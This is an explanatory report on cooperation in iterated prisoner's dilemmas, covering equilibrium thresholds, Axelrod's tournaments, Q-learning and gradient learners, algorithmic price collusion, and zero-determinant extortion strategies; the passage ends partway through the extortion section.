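# Do intelligent agents learn to cooperate in iterated prisoner's dilemmas, and can they change the game to favour cooperation?

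## What is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and why can repetition make cooperation rational?

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised it in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Either one gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, but if both inform, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Economists use the game to study price wars, and biologists use it to study animals that trade favours. A Google Scholar search for its name returned 49,600 results in 2018, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

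In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play many rounds and can react to earlier moves. This gives even a purely selfish player a reason to cooperate, because defecting in one round can lead the other player to stop cooperating in later ones. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the players are to meet again and on what each expects the other to do.

### A single round

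Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the payoffs T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection) and S (the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone). Here T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers to test language models. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

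If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 instead of 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, one that is best for a player whatever the others do, and being more intelligent does not change that. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

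### How the threat of retaliation works

The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another round follows the current one. (The same algebra applies if the game never ends and a player gives each next round a weight of δ relative to the current one.) A strategy for the repeated game is a rule for what to do after every possible history. "Always defect" ignores the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever.

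Against an opponent who uses grim trigger, a player who always cooperates earns R in every round, for an expected total of R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once earns T in that round and P in every round after it, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

and multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

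**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

The numerator is the one-off gain from defecting on a cooperator. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the defector's loss in each later round. With the payoffs above, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. At δ = 1/2, both plans are worth 4. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 20 and defection 12.

Two players who both use grim trigger are therefore in a Nash equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2. This equilibrium is also subgame perfect, which means that the players' threats and promises would be worth carrying out after every possible history. After a defection, both players defect forever, and neither gains by returning to cooperation alone, so each would want to carry out the threat.

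Tit-for-tat has the same threshold of 1/2 with these payoffs, but its threat is less credible. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake and the other retaliates, they alternate defections from then on, and the retaliator earns 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. If the other player ignores the mistake, both go back to earning 2 a round. Ignoring it is worth more for any δ above 1/2, so a selfish player would rather not retaliate. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium that is not subgame perfect. Grim trigger's threat is credible, but a single mistake ends cooperation permanently.

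### Why cooperation is only one of many equilibria

Permanent defection by both players is still an equilibrium when the game is repeated. If the other player always defects, cooperating does not change their later moves, so each round is equivalent to the one-round game and defecting is the best reply. This holds for every δ, and the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

The folk theorem, a family of results, describes the range of outcomes between these extremes. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) summarise it in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* as showing that an equilibrium can support nearly any individually rational payoff once the horizon is long enough. A payoff is individually rational if it is at least what a player can secure without the other's help, which here is 1 a round. Two patient players can average 2 each or 1 each. They can also settle into a lopsided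 pattern in which one cooperates in every round while the other defects in every third, for averages of 4/3 and 7/3. Extortion strategies aim for outcomes of this kind by making cooperation the other player's best reply while securing a larger share of the gains. The theorem therefore shows that selfish players can cooperate in equilibrium, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

What a player should do then turns on what the other is likely to do. Suppose the other player uses either grim trigger or always defect, and consider the expected total for each reply:

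| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| **Always defect** | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

If the two possibilities are equally likely, grim trigger does at least as well when the sum of its row is at least the sum of the row below. The δP/(1 − δ) terms cancel, which leaves (R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − S, or

**δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).**

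With the payoffs above, this threshold is 2/3. It is higher than 1/2 because it includes the loss from being the only cooperator, which depends on S and which the earlier condition ignores. Game theorists say that grim trigger is risk dominant over always defect when δ exceeds this threshold. More generally, with these payoffs, grim trigger is the better choice if the probability that the other player also uses it is at least (1 − δ)/δ. This minimum falls from 1 at δ = 1/2 to 1/9 at δ = 0.9.

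Experiments with people support the idea that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium is too weak a guide to whether people will cooperate. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation can prevail as players gain experience, but under conditions stricter than subgame perfection or even risk dominance. In their 2016 survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, they report that cooperation is more likely where it can be an equilibrium. The thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 are best read as marking where cooperation becomes possible and where it becomes a reasonable gamble.

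### When the players know which round is the last

Everything so far assumes that another round may always follow. Suppose instead that both players know the game has exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there is no later round to influence, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, leaves defection in every round as the only equilibrium outcome for any known number of rounds.

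Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, called the result disturbing because people in experiments commonly cooperate for at least some time and earn more than they would in equilibrium. In their explanation, the players are still selfish and rational, but the column player thinks there is a small probability, ε, that the row player can play only tit-for-tat. If a selfish row player departs from tit-for-tat, the column player learns the truth, backward induction applies and both defect for the remaining rounds. When many rounds remain, the row player gains more by preserving the column player's doubt than by defecting once. So a selfish row player imitates tit-for-tat, and the column player does best to cooperate until near the end, whether facing a real tit-for-tat player or an imitator.

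Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on ε and the payoffs and does not grow with the length of the game. To state their bound they rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, and they write a for the temptation and b for the sucker's payoff. Leave aside any equilibrium that another equilibrium improves on for one player at no cost to the other. In those that remain, nobody defects while more than

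1 + (2a − 4b + 2ε)/ε

rounds remain. The matrix above gives a = 2 and b = −1, and the expression becomes 3 + 8/ε. A 10% chance of tit-for-tat therefore confines defection to the last 83 rounds, and a 1% chance to the last 803, whether the game runs for a thousand rounds or a million. In a game of 50 rounds the bound guarantees nothing at either value. But it is a loose one, as Kreps and colleagues point out: for one set of values the formula yields ten rounds where defection should in fact appear only in the last.

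Cooperation can be rational even when one player only pretends to doubt that the other is selfish. Suppose the row player is selfish and the column player knows it, but the row player is not sure that the column player knows. Cooperating until near the end is still rational, because the row player hopes to deceive the column player, who benefits from pretending to be deceived. Backward induction therefore requires common knowledge of selfishness, meaning that both players know they are selfish, both know that both know, and so on without end. The outcome also depends on the kind of doubt. If only one particular player might enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake, both players defect throughout. If each player thinks the other might, there is an equilibrium with cooperation, as well as others without it.

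Doubt about the length of the game has a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to enable cooperation. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly in an experiment and judged that it predicted people's play well.

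### Axelrod's tournaments

This leaves open which strategy a player should use against strangers. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held a computer tournament to find out, and published the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) as a "primer" on playing the game well. He recruited entrants mainly from experts in game theory, and fourteen submitted programs. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Total points determined the ranking. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 points each in a game, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

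Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504 points, against 500 for the runner-up. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect. He then ran a second tournament with 63 entries from people who had seen his analysis of the first, and tit-for-tat won again. This time the entrants did not know how long each game would last. Axelrod drew the lengths in advance from a distribution in which each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so δ was about 0.9965. For his payoffs the two thresholds derived above are 1/2 and 3/5, so the conditions were about as favourable to cooperation as they could be. He credited tit-for-tat's success to its being nice, quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy for the other player to understand.

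Tit-for-tat can never outscore the player it faces. It wins tournaments by tying with many opponents at high scores, so its rank depends on who those opponents are. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, showed this dependence in Axelrod's original tournament. Two of the programs that were not nice had largely determined the order among the eight that were, and Axelrod himself called these two "kingmakers". When Rapoport and colleagues ranked the eight nice programs using only their original scores against each other, tit-for-tat tied for last. The margins were only a handful of points in 600, so this ranking is weak evidence against tit-for-tat as a way to play. They also split the fifteen programs into three groups, in each of the 756,756 possible ways, and sent the group winners to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these two-stage tournaments, and the original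 runner-up won 30%.

Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had already made the more basic objection that the strategies available in Axelrod's simulation formed a restricted game with a continuum of purely cooperative equilibria and no equilibrium of pure defection. In Nachbar's own simulations, which preserved the equilibrium structure of the full finite game, players eventually exploited cooperation until it disappeared, although partial cooperation could flourish for a long time first.

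Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original Fortran programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with different random seeds. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. Most of the rest went to a more elaborate relative of it by Otto Borufsen, which has ways to escape mutual retaliation and checks every 25 moves whether the opponent seems random or hostile. The programs cooperated 75% of the time overall, probably because many entrants had designed theirs to get along with tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues added 209 later strategies, making a field of 272, Borufsen's program came 16th, ahead of tit-for-tat and all the other original entries. It also beat tit-for-tat when each move had a 1% chance of coming out wrong.

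The earlier *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) varied the mix of strategies far more widely, running more than 45,000 tournaments among random selections from 195 strategies. Tit-for-tat did best in tournaments with a fixed number of rounds and no errors, but even there its median rank was about a third of the way down the table. In tournaments with a random end, defecting strategies dominated once the chance of stopping after each round reached about 10%. Below that level, grim trigger was among the leaders.

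A 10% chance of stopping means a δ of 0.9, well above both thresholds. But those thresholds apply to a player whose opponent retaliates or always defects, whereas a random field also contains many strategies that tolerate exploitation, and these probably raise the defectors' scores. In a follow-up with the same 195 strategies, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, concluded that no known strategy does well across diverse settings. Axelrod's tournaments remain good evidence that reciprocity does well among reciprocators, but they are poor evidence that a capable player in an arbitrary population will find cooperation the winning policy.

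### Strategies that come from learning

Most of the top places in the largest tournaments went to strategies that researchers had trained rather than written by hand. They were trained against the same library of opponents, so their success there is not very surprising, but it shows that searching for higher scores can produce good play.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. An agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule that links states to actions, so that actions with better consequences become more likely. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the state can be just the two moves of the previous round, and the reward is the round's payoff. One common method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate a fraction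 α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The discount factor γ plays the same role as δ, so an agent with γ near 0 gives little weight to the cooperation it might lose in later rounds. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters directly, in the direction that most increases expected reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, and each is part of the others' environment, so the best policy for one keeps changing as the others learn. A naive learner treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment.

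### What "intelligence" can mean here

Whether more intelligent agents cooperate more depends on which ability "intelligent" refers to, and an agent can have one such ability without the others. One is capacity, meaning how much of the game's history an agent can use and how large a model it can fit to that history. Tit-for-tat uses only one past move. Borufsen's program uses much more, which helped it little in the cooperative field of Axelrod's tournament but quite a lot in a noisy or varied field.

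Foresight, or how far ahead an agent looks when choosing a move, is different from memory. An agent with a huge memory and no concern for later rounds will defect. But foresight can also undo cooperation, because an agent that knows which round is last can reason backward from it and conclude that it should defect in every round. The gradient learners that Wolfe and Plotkin study are myopic in another way. They can correctly calculate the payoff of a long game, but they make only small local changes to their strategies and don't account for how the other players will adapt.

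Answering that question requires a model of the other player. The model may cover the other player's current strategy, its beliefs, or how it learns. Beliefs matter in Kreps and colleagues' analysis, for example, because the selfish row player needs to know what the column player suspects.

General reasoning ability, which intelligence tests are meant to measure in people and reasoning benchmarks in language models, may include some of these abilities but not necessarily all of them. It can also make defection more likely where defection is the right choice. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent language models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning.

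### Three ways to reach cooperation

A player can encourage cooperation without changing anything except their own strategy. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat make cooperation the best reply for an opponent who understands them or learns how they work by trial and error.

When the opponent is still learning, a player can also choose moves to influence what the opponent learns to do, which is called opponent shaping. The player may accept a lower payoff now, for instance by punishing for longer than the current round justifies, to teach the opponent that defection leaves it worse off.

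Both approaches leave the payoffs and rules unchanged. The remaining approach is to change the payoffs, the available actions, the information or the matching of players before play begins. For example, a contract can attach payments to actions, or a mediator can act for players who delegate to it. With the matrix above, a binding fine of 2 on every defection cuts the temptation payoff from 3 to 1 and the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to −1. Cooperation then becomes the dominant strategy in a single round, at any δ.

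## Do agents that learn only from their own rewards come to cooperate?

Two naive learners usually end up in mutual defection, even when both are patient enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Cooperation is worthwhile only if the other player retaliates against defection, and at the start of training neither learner does. Each learns that defecting brings more reward, and soon both defect in every round. There are exceptions, but they often depend more on details of the learning rule than on how capable the learner is.

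### Why defection comes first

A Q-learner whose state is the pair of moves in the previous round has four states and two actions, so its table holds eight estimates. Early in training both agents explore, so they move more or less at random. Against a random opponent, with the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used so far, defecting earns 2 a round on average and cooperating earns 1. The opponent's next move is random either way, so cooperating brings no later benefit. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for defecting approaches 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 in every state, and the estimate for cooperating once and then defecting approaches 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. Defecting has the higher estimate in all four states, so both agents defect as they explore less and rely more on their tables.

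Their rewards then drop to 1 a round, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 20 towards 10. A learner that occasionally tries cooperating in that state earns 0 because the other agent defects, so its estimate for cooperating falls too, towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Defection keeps the higher estimate as long as the learner keeps both up to date.

A policy-gradient learner has no such table and adjusts its policy directly. Wolfe and Plotkin give a simple formula for which way it moves when players use reactive strategies. A reactive strategy consists of two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. Let d = p − q be the other player's degree of reciprocity, x the share of rounds in which the learner cooperates, and y the share in which the other player does. In the long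 run y = q + dx, where q also belongs to the other player. With the payoffs above, the learner's average payoff is 1 + 2y − x, or

1 + 2q + (2d − 1)x.

Cooperating more raises this payoff only if d is above 1/2, meaning the other player is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after it defects. For strategies chosen at random, d is zero on average, so the learner usually lowers both of its own probabilities of cooperating. If the other player does the same, both end up always defecting, where d is zero and neither has any reason to change. Caring more about the future would not help, because the formula uses long-run averages and so already assumes unlimited patience.

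### Fixed opponents and learning opponents

Early experiments found much the same contrast between learning against a player who already reciprocates and learning against another learner. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained various Q-learners against tit-for-tat and against each other. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, which means cooperating if the player is patient and the payoffs are those above. They had difficulty against another learner, because its behaviour kept changing and it had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation.

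Sandholm and Crites varied how many past rounds the agents could see, how long they explored and what kind of memory they had. Longer histories and longer exploration helped. But lookup tables did better than recurrent neural networks, at least with the training methods of 1996, even though recurrent networks can in theory retain information from any earlier round.

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against a fixed library of more than 170 others instead of a changing opponent. They mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which kept the best 10 of 40 candidates, varied them, and repeated this for 500 generations. This is reinforcement learning only in a broad sense, since the strategies did not learn during a game. Harper and colleagues then ran a tournament of 176 strategies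 50,000 times, with Axelrod's payoffs. The top eleven were all trained strategies. The best averaged 2.955 points a round, close to the 3 points for steady mutual cooperation.

The three best strategies never defected first and were quick to retaliate. A program that always defected outscored its opponent in about 162 of its 175 matches, yet it was not among the top fifteen on points. Most of the trained strategies also used several rounds of history and did better than existing strategies that remember only one, so the extra memory was useful here. But several opponents in the library retaliated harshly, so a candidate that defected too freely lost points from the first generation onward. Two agents that are both just starting to learn don't give each other this incentive to cooperate. Harper and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that optimisation leads to cooperation when opponents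 already reciprocate, but little evidence of how reciprocity starts.

### Larger networks in Gathering and Wolfpack

In a matrix game, cooperating and defecting are equally easy. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies games in which agents have to learn how to cooperate and how to defect, as well as which to choose. Its two games take place on a grid, where agents see only nearby squares and choose among eight actions, such as stepping, turning and firing a beam.

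In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and each apple grows back after a delay. The agents can also fire a beam at each other, and an agent hit twice is out of the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the other agent lets the shooter collect apples alone. Leibo and colleagues treated frequent use of the beam as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. Hunting alone counts as defection.

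Each agent was a naive learner with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from an image of the agent's surroundings. The agents became more aggressive when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the other agent for longer. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone. In Wolfpack, they hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger.

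To check that these games were social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues trained some policies under conditions that produced peaceful behaviour and others under conditions that produced aggressive behaviour. They then matched the policies in pairs and put the average rewards in a two-by-two table. Both games often had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, although some versions of Wolfpack had those of other social dilemmas.

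They then compared two network sizes. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. In both games, the extra capacity made the harder behaviour more common. In Gathering, hitting a moving target is harder than picking apples, which needs almost no attention to the other agent. In Wolfpack, coordinating a joint hunt is harder than hunting alone. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for general readers, adds that agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering at every level of scarcity.

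It is plausible that the effect of capacity depends on whether cooperation or defection is harder to carry out, but this explanation came after the result, and the experiment tested only two games and two sizes of a small network. Still, the experiment is a clear counterexample to any general claim that capacity favours cooperation, or that it favours defection.

Agents with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to future rewards, defected more in both games. In the theory of repeated games, a higher discount factor makes cooperation easier to sustain, but only if defection has bad consequences later. In Gathering, the more patient agents probably defected more because the benefit of removing a rival arrives only later, so an impatient agent has less reason to do it.

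Agents that learn only from their own rewards are now mainly of historical interest. One later line of work built reciprocity into agents. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) used deep learning to extend a successful prisoner's dilemma strategy to more complex games. Another line of work gave agents a model of how the other player learns.

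### How Q-learners can escape mutual defection

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that even without such additions, Q-learners can move from mutual defection to cooperation under certain conditions. The learners pass through a rule called lose-shift, then reach Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

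| Rule | After both cooperated | After only one defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| **Lose-shift** | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| **Pavlov** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| **Grim trigger** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

The proof assumes that one Q-table controls both players, that the table records only the previous round, and that the initial estimates are optimistic. An example shows why optimism matters. Raise the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 2.5, and let γ = 0.6. Permanent mutual defection is then worth 2.5 and permanent cooperation 6.25. Suppose the table starts with these estimates:

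- after mutual defection, 4.5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating;
- after mutual cooperation, 5.5 for defecting and 5 for cooperating.

After a round in which only one player defected, the table also favours defecting. Both players therefore start by defecting in every round, and the estimate of 4.5 falls towards its true value of 2.5. Once it drops below 3, cooperating looks better, and since both players use the same table, both switch at once. They are now using lose-shift, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Starting from a round of mutual cooperation, this alternation is worth only about 3.9, so the estimate of 5.5 for defecting after mutual cooperation starts to fall. When it drops below 5, both players start cooperating after mutual cooperation too, and the estimate for doing so rises towards 6.25. Both are now using Pavlov, and they continue to use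 it.

This outcome is certain if the learner never explores. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a learner that explores rarely and adjusts its estimates in small steps reaches either Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability. They call both policies cooperative, but two players who use lose-shift defect in every other round. In their simulations, learners that made a random move 20% of the time never cooperated.

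Pavlov must also be an equilibrium. A player who defects against it gains T − R at once, and then both players defect for one round, which costs R − P, before cooperation resumes. So Pavlov deters defection only if

γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

With a reward of 2.5, the threshold for the discount factor is 1/3. With either the original payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 or Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold is 1. No discount factor below 1 is high enough in those two games, so the proof does not cover either of the standard examples in this report so far.

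The shared table is an equally serious restriction. It makes both players switch at the same moment. With separate tables, the first player to try cooperating would probably meet a defection and lower its estimate of cooperation's value. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that the proof depends on a shared table but point to simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time. They also trained a neural network version, which defected in every state after 500 rounds against a random opponent and then learned Pavlov by playing against itself.

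Experiments are therefore needed to show how often ordinary pairs of Q-learners cooperate. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Q-learners, each with its own table, with pairs of people in twelve versions of the game. All versions had T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and they combined three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors from 0.5 to 0.95. With standard settings for the algorithm, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions, and significantly more in eight. The algorithms never cooperated when the reward and the discount factor were both low.

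The two groups also used different strategies to cooperate. People mostly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger, while the algorithms used tit-for-tat and Pavlov but hardly ever grim trigger. Some algorithms settled on a rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift and describe as previously undocumented. It is the same rule as lose-shift, the halfway stage in Bertrand and colleagues' proof, so some pairs seem to stop at a stage that the learners in the proof move past. When the algorithms changed partners within a larger group during training, this rule disappeared and grim trigger became common.

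### Gradient learners in a population

Pairs of gradient learners do worse than pairs of Q-learners, but a large population of gradient learners can learn to cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners with reactive strategies, each of which played all the others before every update. They drew the initial strategies at random. When all players learned at the same rate, the population ended up always defecting. When learning rates varied widely, from 0.01 to 0.39, it ended up playing generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after the other player cooperates and sometimes cooperates after a defection.

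Cooperation recovers because of a few slow learners that start out with a strong tendency to return cooperation. At first almost everyone gains by cooperating less, and the fast learners quickly become defectors. The slow learners also stop forgiving defections, but later, when most of the others already defect. Because defectors almost never cooperate, these slow learners have few chances to return cooperation, so there is little pressure to stop doing so and they keep their reciprocity. They do well enough against each other that the others begin to gain by reciprocating too. Once reciprocity is common, players also gain by forgiving, and forgiveness rises until they forgive about half of all defections. At that level d = 1/2, the threshold in the formula above, and no player gains by cooperating more or less.

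Different learning rates lead to cooperation in these simulations because they preserve reciprocity through the early decline. When Wolfe and Plotkin gave everyone the same low learning rate after the decline, the population still reached cooperation. A population that had learned at a uniform rate until then still ended in defection when they introduced varied rates. Small random errors in learning also led a population with uniform rates to cooperation. Varied rates also let cooperation recover from a shock. Wolfe and Plotkin randomly displaced players from generous tit-for-tat in 500 simulations of each kind. Every player went back to always returning cooperation when rates varied, but none did when the rate was uniform.

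The players in this model are not very realistic, since they calculate their gradients exactly and against the whole population. Cooperation is less likely when its benefit is small relative to what the cooperator gives up, and results in populations of ten were mixed. An isolated pair still ended in mutual defection, even with random errors. Cooperation in this model requires enough players for some reciprocators to survive, but it doesn't require any of them to be more intelligent.

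### When cooperation between sellers harms buyers

Whether cooperation between learners is desirable depends on who else is affected. Two shops that sell the same product face something like a prisoner's dilemma, because each earns more by undercutting the other, but both earn more if both keep prices high than if both cut them. If the shops cooperate, they are colluding, and their customers pay higher prices.

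By 2015, a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers used pricing algorithms, according to research that Bertrand and colleagues cite. The best-known simulations, in Calvano and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2020), found that Q-learners often come to charge collusive prices without being instructed to. Klein (2021) found the same. The main evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where Assad and colleagues (2024) found that pricing software raised profit margins only when competing stations also used it. We would expect this pattern if the algorithms soften competition with each other, but margins alone cannot show how they do it.

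One possibility is that the algorithms learn to punish price cuts. In the simulations, as Kasberger and colleagues describe them, average prices drop after one algorithm undercuts the other and then gradually rise again. This looks like retaliation followed by forgiveness. The alternative is that the algorithms simply explore too little. An algorithm that has rarely tried a lower price may have a poor or outdated estimate of what it would earn, and so may keep charging a high price that it could profitably undercut. Calvano and colleagues put the question in the title of a 2023 paper, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*

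The second explanation remains possible, because even algorithms with no memory can sustain partial cooperation. Such algorithms cannot punish defection, since they have no record of what the other player did. Bertrand and colleagues summarise a mathematical analysis of memoryless Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma by Banchio and Mantegazza (2022). These learners never settle on a higher estimated value for cooperation than for defection. For some payoffs and exploration rates, however, the two estimates can settle at the same value, and the learners then cooperate part of the time. High prices in a simulation therefore do not establish that the algorithms have learned to punish.

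The two explanations are also compatible. In the example above, the learners leave mutual defection only because their estimate for cooperating is out of date, and more exploration would have corrected it. But the strategy they reach punishes defection, and when γ is high enough, the punishment makes defecting unprofitable. So two sellers can reach high prices through poor exploration, and retaliation can then keep prices high.

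If high prices come only from poor exploration, buyers should see prices fall as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm will learn to undercut its rival. If high prices rest on retaliation, a better algorithm will learn that undercutting is unprofitable. The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma is mixed. In Bertrand and colleagues' simulations, cooperation was likely when random moves were rare and disappeared when they were frequent. The timing of exploration may also matter, since their neural network version explored heavily at first and rarely later, and still reached Pavlov. Kasberger and colleagues found that algorithms set to explore more cooperated more than people did when both the reward and the discount factor were very high. This is hard to reconcile with the view that cooperation between algorithms always comes from a failure to explore.

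## Does anticipating how the other player learns lead to cooperation?

Agents that anticipate each other's learning often learn to cooperate where naive learners would end in mutual defection. But an agent that can steer another's learning can also exploit that agent, and when only one of them can steer, exploitation usually gives it a higher payoff than equal cooperation. Most of the evidence for cooperation comes from pairs in which both agents can steer and both are still adapting.

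### Strategies that tie the two scores together

A player can have this kind of influence over the other player without learning. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a fixed strategy that depends only on the previous round can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does.

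Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating. Player 1 cooperates with probability p₁ after both cooperated, p₂ after only player 1 cooperated, p₃ after only player 2 cooperated, and p₄ after both defected. Let v₁ to v₄ be the long-run shares of rounds with each of these outcomes. Player 1 cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. The same share must equal v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄, because every round follows one of the four outcomes. Subtracting one from the other gives

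v₁(p₁ − 1) + v₂(p₂ − 1) + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄ = 0.

Player 2 can influence the shares, but player 1 alone chooses the numbers that multiply them. Suppose player 1 makes each of these numbers equal to a times player 1's payoff in that outcome, plus b times player 2's payoff, plus a constant c. The equation then becomes

**a·s₁ + b·s₂ + c = 0,**

where s₁ and s₂ are the players' average scores. Press and Dyson reached the same result by making a determinant equal zero, so they called these zero-determinant strategies.

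With a = 0, player 1 can fix the other player's score at any value from P to R. The generous tit-for-tat that Wolfe and Plotkin's population settled on is one such strategy. With the payoffs used throughout this report, it gives the other player exactly 2 points per round.

To extort player 2, player 1 chooses the relation s₁ − P = χ(s₂ − P). The extortion factor χ is the ratio of player 1's gain over mutual defection to player 2's. The table shows how to calculate a strategy with χ = 2 for the running example's payoffs, where P = 1. Dividing the fourth column by 5 keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

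| Previous round | Extortioner's payoff − 1 | Other's payoff − 1 | Extortioner's gain − 2 × other's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 |
| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | −1 | 2 | −5 | 1 − 5/5 = 0 |
| **Only the other cooperated** | 2 | −1 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| **Both defected** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The resulting strategy cooperates 80% of the time after the other player cooperates and always defects after the other player defects. If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2, and the other player averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. Their gains over mutual defection are 1.2 and 0.6, as the factor of 2 requires. Tit-for-tat is the special case with χ = 1, in which the two gains are equal.

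### Why a learner gives in

Against this extortioner, a player who cooperates in a share x of rounds averages a score of 1 + 0.6x per round. Cooperating more therefore raises the player's score, but it raises the extortioner's score twice as fast. A learner that tries to increase its own reward moves to full cooperation and earns 1.6, which is less than an equal partner would get but more than the 1 it would earn by always defecting.

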